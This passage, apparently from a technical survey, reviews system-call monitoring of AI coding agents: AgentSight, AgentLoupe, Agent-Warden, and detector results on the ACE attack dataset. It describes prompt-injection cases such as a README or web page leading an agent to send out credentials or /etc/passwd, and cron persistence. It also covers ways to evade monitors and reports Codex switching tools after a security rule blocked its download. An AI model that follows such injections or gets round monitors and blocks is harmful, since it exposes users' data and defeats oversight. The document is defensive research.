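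An agent's behavior also varies between runs of the same request. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of a coding agent on software tasks. One task, run three times, took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the three solutions used different strategies and changed different numbers of files. Across all the tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes. Time and memory measurements are only indirect evidence about system calls.

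King and colleagues recorded system calls. On the kernel measurements most useful for detection, the median for harmful sessions matched the median for harmless ones, and the two groups differed mainly in the top tenth of values. A later section covers how well detectors can use that difference.

### A request to fix a test

If a user writes, "The date test is failing, please fix it," the agent might take the steps below. The table lists only the most informative system calls, because starting Python alone produces hundreds.

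| Agent's step | System calls | The same calls from a mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test with `pytest` | `clone`, then `execve` for a shell and for Python | Alarming, because intruders often start a shell |
| Searches the project with `grep -r` | `execve`, then `openat` and `read` on hundreds of files | Alarming, because a mail server has no reason to read them |
| Installs a missing package with `pip` | `connect`, `read`, then `write` to new files | Alarming, because it may be downloading an attacker's program |
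| Corrects the date function | `openat` for writing, `write`, `rename` | Alarming if the file contains program code |
| Runs the test again | `execve`, then `read` on the changed file | Alarming, because the code is only seconds old |
| Sends the result to the model | `write` and `read` on an open connection | Ordinary if the address is familiar |

Security products already raise alarms about the work of coding agents, even though every step can be a sensible part of the job. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers a week of alerts in June 2026 from Windows computers with coding agents. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity, counted by affected machines, and rules against suspicious execution accounted for 28.8%.

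In one case, the agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders also use for downloads. When a rule blocked the download, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another Windows utility. Human intruders also try one tool after another. Sophos concluded that some rules need adjusting for agents, while others should keep raising alarms because the activity is risky whoever starts it.

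The project's README file might contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to upload the user's cloud credentials to a "build server". An agent that follows it reads a file in the user's home directory, connects to an outside address and sends data. Installing the package may have involved the same calls in the same order, with only the arguments different, since pip can read its settings from the home directory. A rule about the credentials file would catch the theft, but it would also raise an alarm if the user asked the agent to deploy the project to the cloud.

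### Profiling something narrower than the agent

Hernández and Lo Prete, who work for the security company Sysdig, argue that coding agents resemble interactive users more than conventional programs. If so, profiles of agents may raise as many false alarms as the early profiles of users did. Hernández and Lo Prete consider profiling agents a promising approach but a still unsolved problem. In the meantime, they have written rules for four situations: someone installs an agent, another program opens an agent's settings, an agent reads a sensitive file, or someone starts an agent with its safety controls off.

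One alternative is to profile each tool server. A server that only looks up the weather has a narrow job, whatever the agent is doing. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested a related idea on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions whose descriptions gave no hint of the change. Their system applied written rules to each tool's description, system calls and observed effects. It classified 88% of the tools correctly, with an F1 of 0.86 for the malicious ones, which means it rejected six of the eight malicious tools and admitted all the harmless ones.

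That is a good result for a small test, though a tool that misbehaves only on certain inputs might pass. The shell is a larger problem because it is also a tool, and its profile would have to be nearly as broad as a profile of the whole agent. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that shell commands made up 50.5% to 87.8% of tool calls on the benchmark DABStep, depending on the model, and 53.2% to 79.5% on Terminal Bench.

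Another option is to profile each type of task separately, which looks more promising for some types than others. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents that answer questions from a document index or search the web keep one tool container running, and that their average and peak memory use differ by less than 1%. In coding tasks, the peak is two to four times the average. Agents that retrieve documents may therefore be regular enough to profile, although their system calls could vary even when their memory use is steady.

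Coding also has some regularities. In the runs recorded by Zheng and colleagues, tests took up 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45% with another. But a profile based on such regularities would depend on the model and on the software around it. King and colleagues trained a detector on sessions from Claude Code, which always writes temporary files under `/tmp`. They found it much less accurate on another agent program, which left no such files in 57% of sessions, and traced most of the drop to one feature, the number of paths under `/tmp`.

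A single session provides very little data for building a profile. The coding runs typically lasted 5 to 11 minutes, with most file reading in the first 30% of the run and most shell commands between 40% and 80%. A monitor trained on the first few minutes would therefore flag ordinary work later in the run.

The definition of normal behavior for a session would instead have to come from the user's request. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a system call is necessary and safe for the task, as part of a blocking system that a later section covers. Joos and Pradel argue that fixed rules are often too loose and too strict at once. In one of their tests, a set of handwritten rules missed a malicious tool but blocked seven harmless actions. Their method is closer to writing a new specification for every request than to learning a profile of normal behavior,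 and it requires the monitor to know what the user asked for.

### Inference servers and training jobs

A normal profile should work much better for some other AI programs. An inference server loads a trained model and answers requests by repeating the same computation. A training job reads a batch of data, updates the model and starts again, occasionally saving a copy of the model. The text of a request changes the numbers in an inference server's memory but should hardly affect its system calls. If the server started a shell, that would be strong evidence of a break-in.

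Zheng and colleagues give some indirect support for this contrast by comparing their coding agent with published figures for other cloud workloads:

| | Microservices | Batch jobs | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Continuous | Minutes to hours | 5 to 11 minutes |
| Processor use | 10% to 40% | 80% to 100% | Below 13% on average, with peaks above 175% of one core |
| Peak memory compared with average | 2 to 3 times | About equal | Up to 15.4 times |
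| Repeatability | Mostly deterministic | Deterministic | 1.8-fold difference in time on the same task |

An inference server resembles a microservice, a small program that runs continuously and answers requests, and a training job is a type of batch job. But the comparison doesn't cover either one separately, and it includes no system-call traces or attacks. A direct test would record the system calls of both for several weeks, including restarts and updates, and count the false alarms.

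Even a very stable profile would miss some attacks. An inference server normally reads the model file and sends data over the network, so an intruder who made it send out the model might cause no unusual system calls. Profiles of training jobs can be less stable because researchers often edit the code between runs, though a profile of the main loop may last longer than a profile of everything around it.

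### What each record leaves out

An agent program usually keeps its own log of the user's request, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. The log can miss anything a tool does but doesn't report. Joos and Pradel built a tool called `validate_patch` that, as described, checks whether a proposed code change is well formed, but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. The agent's log shows an ordinary tool call and a correct answer, while a system-call trace shows the deletion.

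The sessions King and colleagues recorded include a similar attack, in which a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log file. Neither step appears in the agent's transcript. A script that starts another script is hard to monitor for the same reason. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a blocking system, notes that a monitor can't observe such indirect actions by intercepting tool calls.

A record that doesn't depend on the agent or its tools is therefore useful. A tool's author decides what the tool reports, but the tool still has to make a system call to delete a file, and that call can be recorded in the kernel.

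System calls show an action but not the request behind it. The security company Elastic investigated a July 2026 case in which commands run under Claude Code on a developer's Mac sent a user name and password to a temporary web address and fetched spending figures. The commands also opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running. An intruder might do all of this, but so might a developer who wants to check a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic's analysts couldn't tell from the recorded activity which explanation was right.

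This is a harder version of the problem with the payment program described earlier. There, a monitor could tell the harmless execution from the harmful one by recording more of the program's internal steps. With an agent, two executions can have identical internal steps, and one can still be harmful because the user didn't ask for it. Deleting a folder called `build` is fine if the user wanted to rebuild from scratch, but not if the folder held the only copy of their work.

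Some attacks on agents hardly affect the system calls. In one type that King's group recorded, the agent retrieves a document that manipulates its answer. The harm is in the text the user reads, and the calls are much like those of any other session.

### AgentSight: joining requests to actions

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to close both gaps with AgentSight, which records the messages between an agent and its model alongside the kernel events. It works in four steps.

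1. It reads the conversation. Agents normally encrypt their messages to the model, so recording network traffic would yield only scrambled data. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to two functions in the encryption library, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. It copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption, without any change to the agent.
2. It records kernel events, including the start of new programs, the opening of files and network connections. A filter inside the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants in the process tree.
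3. It joins the two records using three clues. The process that acts should descend from the agent, the action should follow a model's reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the call's arguments may contain a file name, web address or command from the reply.
4. It gives the joined record to a second language model, which looks for suspicious activity and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

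In the example of the failing test, the model's reply might contain the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py`. If a child process of the agent makes an `execve` call with those words 80 milliseconds later, all three clues connect the call to the agent. If the test starts a helper program ten seconds later, only the process tree connects the helper to the agent.

Zheng's group tested AgentSight in three case studies, including one attack. In the attack, they asked an agent to download and build a C program. The project's README file led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the system's list of user accounts, `/etc/passwd`, to an outside server. AgentSight merged the 521 events it recorded into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal.

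The other two cases concerned wasted effort. In one, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments. In the other, six agents working on the same software held each other up by locking files. The case studies show that the joined record can explain what happened, but recall can't be estimated from a single attack. The group also didn't report how often the second model would raise a false alarm. That model reads text that an attacker may have written, so it could also be a target for prompt injection.

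Two groups have measured how much AgentSight slows an agent down. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the measurement on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code:

| Task | Zheng and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The slowdown seems small, but the exact figures are unreliable. Zheng's group ran each task three times, and the 4.9% slowdown for writing code was a difference of 1.1 seconds. The model's response time can easily vary by more than that.

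Bao and colleagues also point out a type of attack that AgentSight can't trace. Suppose a compromised agent uses cron, the system's scheduling service, to schedule a malicious script to run every hour, and then exits. An hour later, cron runs the script. The new process doesn't descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second, so nothing links it to the original conversation.

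Their own system, AgentLoupe, deals with this by attaching a label for the conversation to every file the agent writes. A process that later opens the file gets the label too. In a test of this attack, AgentLoupe traced the script's network connection back to the exchange that had created the script. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao's group hasn't yet measured how often the labels are wrong or missing.

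### Agent-Warden: following files between processes

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address the same problem of delayed actions, but their monitor ignores the conversation. It gives each process and file a mark of 1 if the agent may have influenced it and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with a mark of 1, which spreads according to four rules:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it switches to running another program.
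- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file. The mark stays if someone renames the file.
- A process that reads from a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

If an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, the update is

new mark of *v* = (old mark of *v*) OR (mark of *u*),

so the result is 1 if either mark was 1. Here is how the marks spread if an agent starts a script that writes a file, and an unrelated program reads it later:

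| Event | Agent | Script | File | Unrelated program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent starts the script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The script writes the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The unrelated program reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent-Warden applies these rules with eBPF programs inside the kernel, and only after an operation has succeeded. It can store the marks in a table indexed by process ID, which works on older kernels but requires Agent-Warden to delete old entries because Linux reuses the IDs. It can also attach each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, so the mark disappears when the kernel discards that record.

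Cui's group tested a longer version of the example, in which the script's file was also renamed before an independent monitoring script read it. They compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, a tool that records the events an agent program reports. Langfuse didn't record what the monitoring script did with the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs, with both storage methods and on both types of processor tested. The runs all repeated one scenario the group had designed, so they show that the mechanism is reliable but not how well it works against an unfamiliar attack.

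To measure Agent-Warden's overhead, the group repeated a cycle of process starts and file operations 1,000 times. Agent-Warden made the cycle 3.5% slower on an ARM processor. On a much faster x86 processor, the slowdown was 0.2% with one storage method and 1.1% with the other, both smaller than the variation between rounds.

The rules' main weakness is that marks spread easily. When the agent runs a test, the test program may leave cache files. If the user runs the same test the next day, the process reads those files and becomes marked, although the agent was not involved. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can also mark the wrong parent. If a process outlives its parent, Linux assigns it a new one, which may be the service manager systemd. When the process exits, systemd would be marked, and by the first rule so would every service it started afterwards.

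Agent-Warden can also lose marks. It doesn't follow data through network connections, pipes or shared memory. File marks disappear when the computer restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory. Agent-Warden also doesn't read the conversation, so an analyst learns that the agent influenced a process but not whether the user wanted it to.

### Where to place the monitor

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out requirements for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. The specification compares four places to put such a system:

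| | Gateway between agent and tools | Code inside the agent program | Kernel | Provider's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to bypassing | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the provider |
| Information about an action's meaning | High | Very high | Low | Depends on the provider |
| Information about the request and session | Limited | Full | None | Depends on the provider |
| Usable with agents that run on a provider's computers | No | No | No | Yes |

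These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Errico rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass because a script or tool can avoid a gateway by contacting a server directly, but can't open a connection without a system call.

However, the kernel has no information about what an action is for. Suppose an agent may read the customer database and may also send email. If it reads the customer list and then emails the list to another company, each action is permitted, and whether the combination is a leak depends on what the user asked for. A kernel monitor can enforce a fixed ban, for example on connections to a known malicious address, but it can't determine whether such a combination is a leak. A kernel monitor alone therefore doesn't meet the specification's requirements, and Errico recommends it as a backstop to one of the other three.

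AgentSight is a partial exception to the table because it uses eBPF to obtain the request from outside the agent. However, its record of the conversation is easier to evade than its record of system calls. AgentSight has to find the encryption functions in each agent program, and these programs are packaged differently. For example, Claude Code is a single bundled file and Codex is a compiled Rust program. A process that uses its own encryption code still has to make system calls to send a message, but AgentSight may not be able to read the message.

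## How well system calls separate harmful from harmless agent sessions

Classifiers trained on labelled attacks can pick out many harmful agent sessions from their system calls, but models of normal call order have so far done badly. Most of the evidence comes from King and colleagues, who recorded each session's system calls and conversation, so they could compare the two. The few other measurements on agents mostly use records of tool calls.

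### The recorded sessions

King's group's collection, ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence), contains 4,047 sessions. In each session, the agent program Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, handled one request in a new Docker container. Inside the container, strace recorded 15 types of system call from the agent's process tree, averaging about 3,500 events per session. The group also saved the agent's transcript and the descriptions of the tools that its tool servers offered.

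Running each session in its own container makes it easy to tell which session a call belongs to. When the group ran 30 test sessions, three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong log. An agent built into a code editor is harder to isolate. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't distinguish AI agents from ordinary software on a developer's workstation, so a monitor there may need another way to find the agent's processes.

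The attacks follow 17 scenarios, or threat models. They reach the agent through altered tool servers, files, web pages, the agent's memory files, retrieval and other multi-step chains, or the user's own request. About half the sessions involve tool servers. For these, the group took 31 real third-party servers and wrote the harmful changes by hand. All the credentials were fake.

A planted attack doesn't always cause harm, since the agent may never use the altered tool. In three scenarios the agent always declined to do what the attack asked. The group therefore wrote a test for nearly every attack design that looks for the attack's effect in the records, for example a read of a credentials file followed by data sent to a particular address. A session counts as harmful only if it passes this test:

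| What happened | Sessions | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| The group planted no attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| The agent never used the altered tool | 1,002 | Harmless |
| The attack was of a type that leaves no sign in either record | 66 | Harmless |
| The agent used the altered tool, but the test found no effect | 396 | Left out |
| The test found the attack's effect | 1,358 | Harmful |

Harmful sessions therefore make up 37% of the 3,651 that count towards the results.

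These labels may favour the kernel evidence, because the tests read the same records as the detectors. Of the 141 attack designs, 70 have tests that read only system calls. If such an attack left no recognisable system calls, its session could never count as harmful, so missing it could not lower any detector's score.

Two checks suggest that this effect is limited. Counting the left-out sessions as harmful lowered the trained detectors' AUROCs by at most 0.045. In the second check, the group kept only the 239 harmful sessions whose main sign appeared in the application records, sometimes alongside one in the system calls. Five of the seven trained detectors still did better with system calls than with application records on unfamiliar types of attack.

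### Ten detectors and three views

King and colleagues gave each detector three views of a session. The application view contains the user's request, the tool descriptions, and the tool calls and their results. The kernel view contains the system calls, and the third view combines the two.

Four of the detectors work from 86 numbers per session, 57 of them from the kernel, instead of reading the records directly. The 57 include three numbers for each of 14 system calls: the count, the logarithm of one plus the count, and the call's share of all calls. A session with 40 `execve` calls among 2,000 would contribute 40, 3.71 and 0.02. Others give the ratio of writes to reads, or how many different outside addresses the session contacted. The 57 numbers don't include file names, the addresses themselves or the order of the calls.

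Two of these four detectors, AdaBoost and XGBoost, build a series of small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The others, TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks already trained on many other data tables. They take the labelled sessions as part of their input and classify new sessions without further training.

The remaining six detectors are language models. They read the transcript as text and the system calls as a short summary that lists the totals, the addresses contacted and the temporary files used. The group gave three large Qwen3 models descriptions of attacks and 14 labelled example sessions, and fine-tuned three smaller models on the labelled sessions.

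When the training data included every type of attack, the detectors did very well. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.922 with the application view, 0.931 with the kernel view and 0.988 with both. To test unfamiliar attacks, the group sorted the attack types into seven families and removed one family at a time from the training data. They also removed the harmless sessions that used the same tool servers or built-in tools as the removed attacks, and tested on both. The averages over the seven families were lower:

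| Detector | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
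| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

All ten detectors did better with system calls than with the application records.

Adding system calls to the application view clearly helped every detector. It's less clear whether a detector with system calls also needs the application view. Using both was clearly better than using system calls alone for four detectors and clearly worse for the fine-tuned Llama. The other five results were inconclusive. King's group think Llama learned details of the application records that didn't carry over to new attacks.

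Small differences in the table mean little, because the standard error of XGBoost's kernel result within a family averaged 0.081 and the smallest family contains only 35 harmful sessions.

The large Qwen3 models also depended heavily on the attack descriptions and examples the group gave them. With both views but neither of these, Qwen3-235B scored 0.520, barely better than chance. Adding the descriptions raised its score to 0.747, and then adding the examples raised it to 0.829.

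### What each view misses

The group also compared the views for each type of attack, averaging over the ten detectors. Some types had too few sessions for the test with removed families, so these results come from the easier test, in which the detectors had trained on the same types:

| Type of attack | Harmful sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration via logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
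| Tampering with audit logs | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Reading credentials directly | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Injected shell commands | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Retrieval injection | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In silent exfiltration via logging, a tool copies a credential into a log, leaving no sign in the transcript. Retrieval injection is nearly the opposite, because the harm is in the text and the system calls hardly change.

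Neither record alone is enough to detect attacks that steer the agent's preferences, for example towards riskier ways of working, but the two together are moderately useful. Three other types of attack, including one in which a tool returns a false answer, leave no sign in either record, so better analysis of the same records wouldn't detect them.

Few harmful sessions are extreme in their system calls. The median session started seven programs in both the harmless and harmful groups. The 90th percentile was 24 programs for harmless sessions and 26 for harmful ones, but the 99th was 63 and 23,453. The largest counts probably come from attacks designed to exhaust the machine's resources, which a simple limit on new processes would also catch. To catch the other attacks, a detector has to combine several smaller differences.

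### Totals work better than ordered calls

King's group also tested the next-call approach from the older literature. They trained an LSTM like the one Kim's group had used in 2016, using only harmless sessions, and scored new sessions by how poorly it predicted their calls. Its AUROC was 0.517. They compared it with four networks trained on labelled sessions, again removing one attack family at a time:

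| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Calls in order | 0.517 |
| BERT, a transformer | Calls in order, in separate windows | 0.553 |
| Set Transformer | Calls without their order | 0.576 |
| Set Transformer | Calls without their order, with details such as paths and addresses | 0.578 |
| BERT | The short summary of totals | 0.836 |

Networks that used the order of events did not do measurably better than those that ignored it. Replacing the raw events with totals helped far more than keeping their order, probably because a network given thousands of separate events must learn which ones to count from a few thousand sessions, while the totals already provide the counts.

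The summary also lists addresses and temporary files, which may account for part of BERT's 0.836. XGBoost is a cleaner comparison because its kernel numbers contain no names. It still scored 0.750, well above all four networks that read raw events.

The large language models showed the same pattern. Given no example sessions, the three Qwen3 models averaged 0.669 with the summary and 0.583 with the complete log in order, even though the log contains more information.

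Despite these results, call order might still be useful if each program is profiled separately. The strace log covers the agent's whole process tree, so calls from a shell, Python and git can appear mixed together. A profile of git alone, like those the New Mexico group built for Unix programs, might expose a tampered copy, but King and colleagues didn't test single-program profiles.

### Falco's default rules

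King's group also applied the default Falco rules that their recordings could support. Every session triggered at least one rule, so Falco's recall and false-positive rate were both 100%.

The rules flag behavior that is unusual on a server but routine for Claude Code. The agent starts bash to run commands, opens `/etc/passwd` while loading libraries and writes hidden temporary files. The rule about unexpected shells, for instance, fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of harmful ones.

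Counting how many different rules a session broke was little better, with an average AUROC of 0.572. The AUROC ranged from 0.42 for attacks that try to persist on the machine to 0.78 for resource exhaustion.

A rule about unusual network ports was slightly informative, firing in 4.6% of harmless sessions and 13.4% of harmful ones. Another rule fired in 2.7% of harmful sessions and no harmless ones, but it detects contact with network addresses reserved for documentation. The group had used those addresses for its imaginary attackers, so the rule would be of little use against real ones. An operator could write exceptions for what Claude Code normally does, but the test doesn't show how well Falco would work with them.

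### Names, addresses and the content of messages

The reserved addresses also cast doubt on the fine-tuned Llama's 0.922, the best result in the main test. The system-call summary it was given listed every address in full, so it could have learned to recognise the fake attackers' addresses instead of anything about the attacks. To check this, the group replaced nearly all outside addresses with one placeholder and most temporary file names with another, keeping the totals and the lengths of the lists the same.

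| Llama's training data | Test data | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.922 | 0.887 to 0.958 |
| Original | Names hidden | 0.620 | 0.551 to 0.690 |
| Names hidden | Names hidden | 0.759 | 0.686 to 0.836 |

The drop to 0.620 is partly due to the test data's unfamiliar format. Retraining removes that problem and gives 0.759, almost the same as XGBoost's 0.750. Llama's large lead over XGBoost on kernel evidence therefore seems to come mainly from names and addresses.

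Using an address is legitimate, since a real monitor can reasonably treat an unfamiliar destination as suspicious. But real attackers don't all use a few reserved ranges, so 0.922 is probably too optimistic. About 0.75 is a better estimate of what the totals alone can achieve on unfamiliar attacks in this collection.

Work on tool calls also suggests that totals leave out important information. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that read the text of tool calls with detectors that had only metadata: each tool's name, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of its response. One type of neural network reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with text, and XGBoost reached 0.975 with text.

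Even with the text, small changes were hard to detect. In one test run, the neural network caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that changed the input alone. The text results may also be somewhat too high because the harmless sessions came from eight models and the attacks all targeted one, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's style.

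*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector for attacks that use an agent's memory to steal data. In such an attack, the agent recalls something from memory and then sends a message. A harmless agent does the same when it looks up a deadline and emails it to the team. The two cases differ only in the recipient, which the detector was designed to ignore, so it flagged 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions.

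An earlier version of the study measured false alarms only on sessions where a defence had stopped a planted attack, so it couldn't show how often ordinary work would trigger an alarm.

### New tasks and another agent

A detector can look accurate because it has learned to recognise the tasks in its training data. Zavrak measured this by splitting the same sessions in two ways. A random split, which could put sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data, gave an AUROC of 0.898 for metadata and 0.992 for text. When the two parts contained different tasks, metadata fell to 0.640 and text only to 0.891.

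XGBoost's application result in ACE fell by a similar amount, from 0.922 to 0.703, when the training data lacked an attack family. The causes may differ, because King's group split the sessions by attack family, while Zavrak split them by task.

King and colleagues also tested four detectors on a different agent, a small Python program running Mistral's model Devstral 2. They recorded 592 sessions and left out 15 with unclear outcomes. For each of five attack families, the detector learned from the Claude Code sessions and then classified sessions of the new agent. This tests a change of agent, but not an unfamiliar type of attack:

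| Attack family | XGBoost, both views | TabPFN, both views | Qwen3-80B, both views | Llama, kernel view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands | 0.941 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stolen credentials | 0.718 | 0.418 | 0.993 | 0.605 |
| Unwanted writes | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.879 |
| Resource exhaustion | 0.806 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Persistence | 0.750 | 0.535 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.842 | 0.662 | 0.998 | 0.849 |

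Llama ranked injected commands perfectly but was not much better than chance on stolen credentials. TabPFN was worse than chance on two families, mainly because it relied on the number of temporary files. An operator who switches agent programs would therefore have to retest the detector, and probably retrain it.

Qwen3-80B scored almost perfectly with only two labelled examples per family, far above its score of 0.810 in the main test. The new collection is probably easier. It has 13 attack designs and seven kinds of harmless session, including simple arithmetic, so the harmful and harmless sessions may differ in obvious ways.

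### Recall when false alarms must be rare

An AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. King's group measured recall at three limits on the false-positive rate for the sessions with tool servers, of which 731 were harmful and 1,140 were not:

| Detector | View | At most 1% | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 0.862 | 0.936 | 0.970 |
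| TabPFN | Both | 0.856 | 0.923 | 0.978 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | Kernel | 0.822 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.733 |

Qwen3-80B failed at the strict limits because it reported its confidence in coarse steps, which gave many sessions the same score. Keeping false alarms at or below 1% required a threshold above the score that most of the detected attacks shared, so the detector caught only five of the 731 attacks. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 73% of attacks with 7.3% false alarms, so it might still be useful for sorting alarms raised by another detector.

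The other three results are impressive, but they come from favourable conditions. The training data included the same types of attack as the test sessions, and the group used those test sessions to choose the thresholds.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. At the 1% false-positive limit, XGBoost caught 630 attacks with 10 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms were real. If only one session in 1,000 were harmful, about 9% of its alarms would be real at the same recall and false-positive rate.

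For comparison, the group ran Cisco's mcp-scanner, which checks tool descriptions for suspicious wording before an agent uses the tools. It caught 15.9% of the attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other sessions. Of the 82 altered servers, 52 had unchanged descriptions, so the scanner had nothing to find in them. XGBoost, which classifies sessions by their system calls, caught 566 of the 615 attacks that the scanner missed, at a threshold of 0.5.

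### Laboratory sessions and ordinary work

Half of the ACE sessions ended within 8.8 seconds and 90% within 22.4 seconds, whereas the coding runs that Zheng's group recorded took several minutes. Longer sessions could make call totals much less useful. If a theft adds 20 calls, they make up about 0.6% of a session of 3,500 calls, but about 0.01% of a session 50 times as long. An operator could divide long sessions into shorter pieces, but that would create more chances of a false alarm per session.

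The network was also artificial. A local server intercepted all outside traffic and accepted every connection, so each attempt to contact an attacker appeared to succeed. On a real network, some attempts would fail and others would lead to longer exchanges. This would change the numbers of `connect` and `sendto` calls, which several of the kernel features depend on.

The researchers supplied the attacks and did not design any of them to evade these detectors. A tool developer who knew that a monitor counted new processes and outside addresses could try to keep both counts normal. This may not take much effort, since the median harmful session already looks much like the median harmless one.

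All ten detectors classified complete sessions, so a good score doesn't show that a detector would have detected the attack early enough to prevent the harm.

### Learning from attacks and learning from normal sessions

Most of the successful detectors in this section are classifiers that learned from labelled attacks. Even when King's group removed one attack family from the training data, the other six remained. Anomaly detection, as the term was used in 1996, is harder because it uses no examples of attacks. The LSTM was the only detector in ACE trained purely on normal sessions, and it did little better than guessing.

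*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* tested a method closer to the original. Its attacks alter an agent's own memory, instructions or settings, which the agent may also change for good reasons. The researchers built a separate stide profile for each of four kinds of work: coding, research, system operations and general assistance. They used windows of six calls and trained on 176 harmless runs, 35 to 51 per kind of work.

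The researchers compared stide with several other kinds of detector, including Falco and one based on provenance graphs. The detectors that detected many of the attacks also flagged much of the agent's legitimate activity, while the more selective ones detected only some of the attacks. Accounting for the kind of work the agent was doing helped only modestly. The researchers attribute this to missing context, since a harmful change to an agent's memory can look the same at the operating-system level as a legitimate one.

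Profiles can work for agents with narrower jobs. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that submits purchase requests. Their software learns from normal runs which tools the agent uses at each stage. A language model then summarises the conditions for each step, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. The software raises an alarm if a new run contains an unfamiliar series of steps or breaks one of these conditions.

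With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 was 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs (3%) for the hospital agent and about 21 in 300 (7%) for the purchasing agent. Both rates would be too high for a busy service. Results depended heavily on the language model. The smaller Gemma-3-27B gave false alarms on about 36% of the hospital agent's normal runs.

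Liu's group also tried the method at a technology company, on an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The method detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered sequences, including some in which the agent wrote its report before checking its findings.

These results fit the old argument that a program needs a narrow job to have a useful normal profile. They are weaker evidence for monitoring system calls, because a tool call includes its purpose and details such as the patient's symptoms. The system calls behind a referral to orthopaedics and a referral to psychiatry might be identical.

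## Responding to an alarm: delaying, blocking and undoing

Most system-call monitors only report what they find. An alarm raised after a session ends helps an investigator, but by then any stolen files have left the machine. Enforcement means intervening before an effect becomes permanent. A monitor can slow a process down, refuse a call before the kernel carries it out, or let a command work on a temporary layer of files and discard the layer if something looks wrong.

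How long the monitor can wait before judging an action depends on whether the effect can be undone. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, so an enforcing monitor can sometimes judge file changes afterwards. It has to judge outgoing network traffic before the data leaves the machine, because nobody can retrieve a password list from someone else's server.

False alarms do more harm when a monitor acts on them than when it only reports them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, nearly all harmless, and its monitor wrongly flags 20 of them. If the monitor only reports, an analyst who needs five minutes per alarm spends 100 minutes on them, and the users notice nothing. If the monitor ends the sessions, it interrupts 20 jobs a day, some of them half finished. An attacker could also shut down a service by making it behave oddly enough to trigger a false alarm.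 Forrest and colleagues consider all-or-nothing responses, such as shutting down a machine, unacceptable if there is even a small probability of error.

### Delays that grow with the evidence

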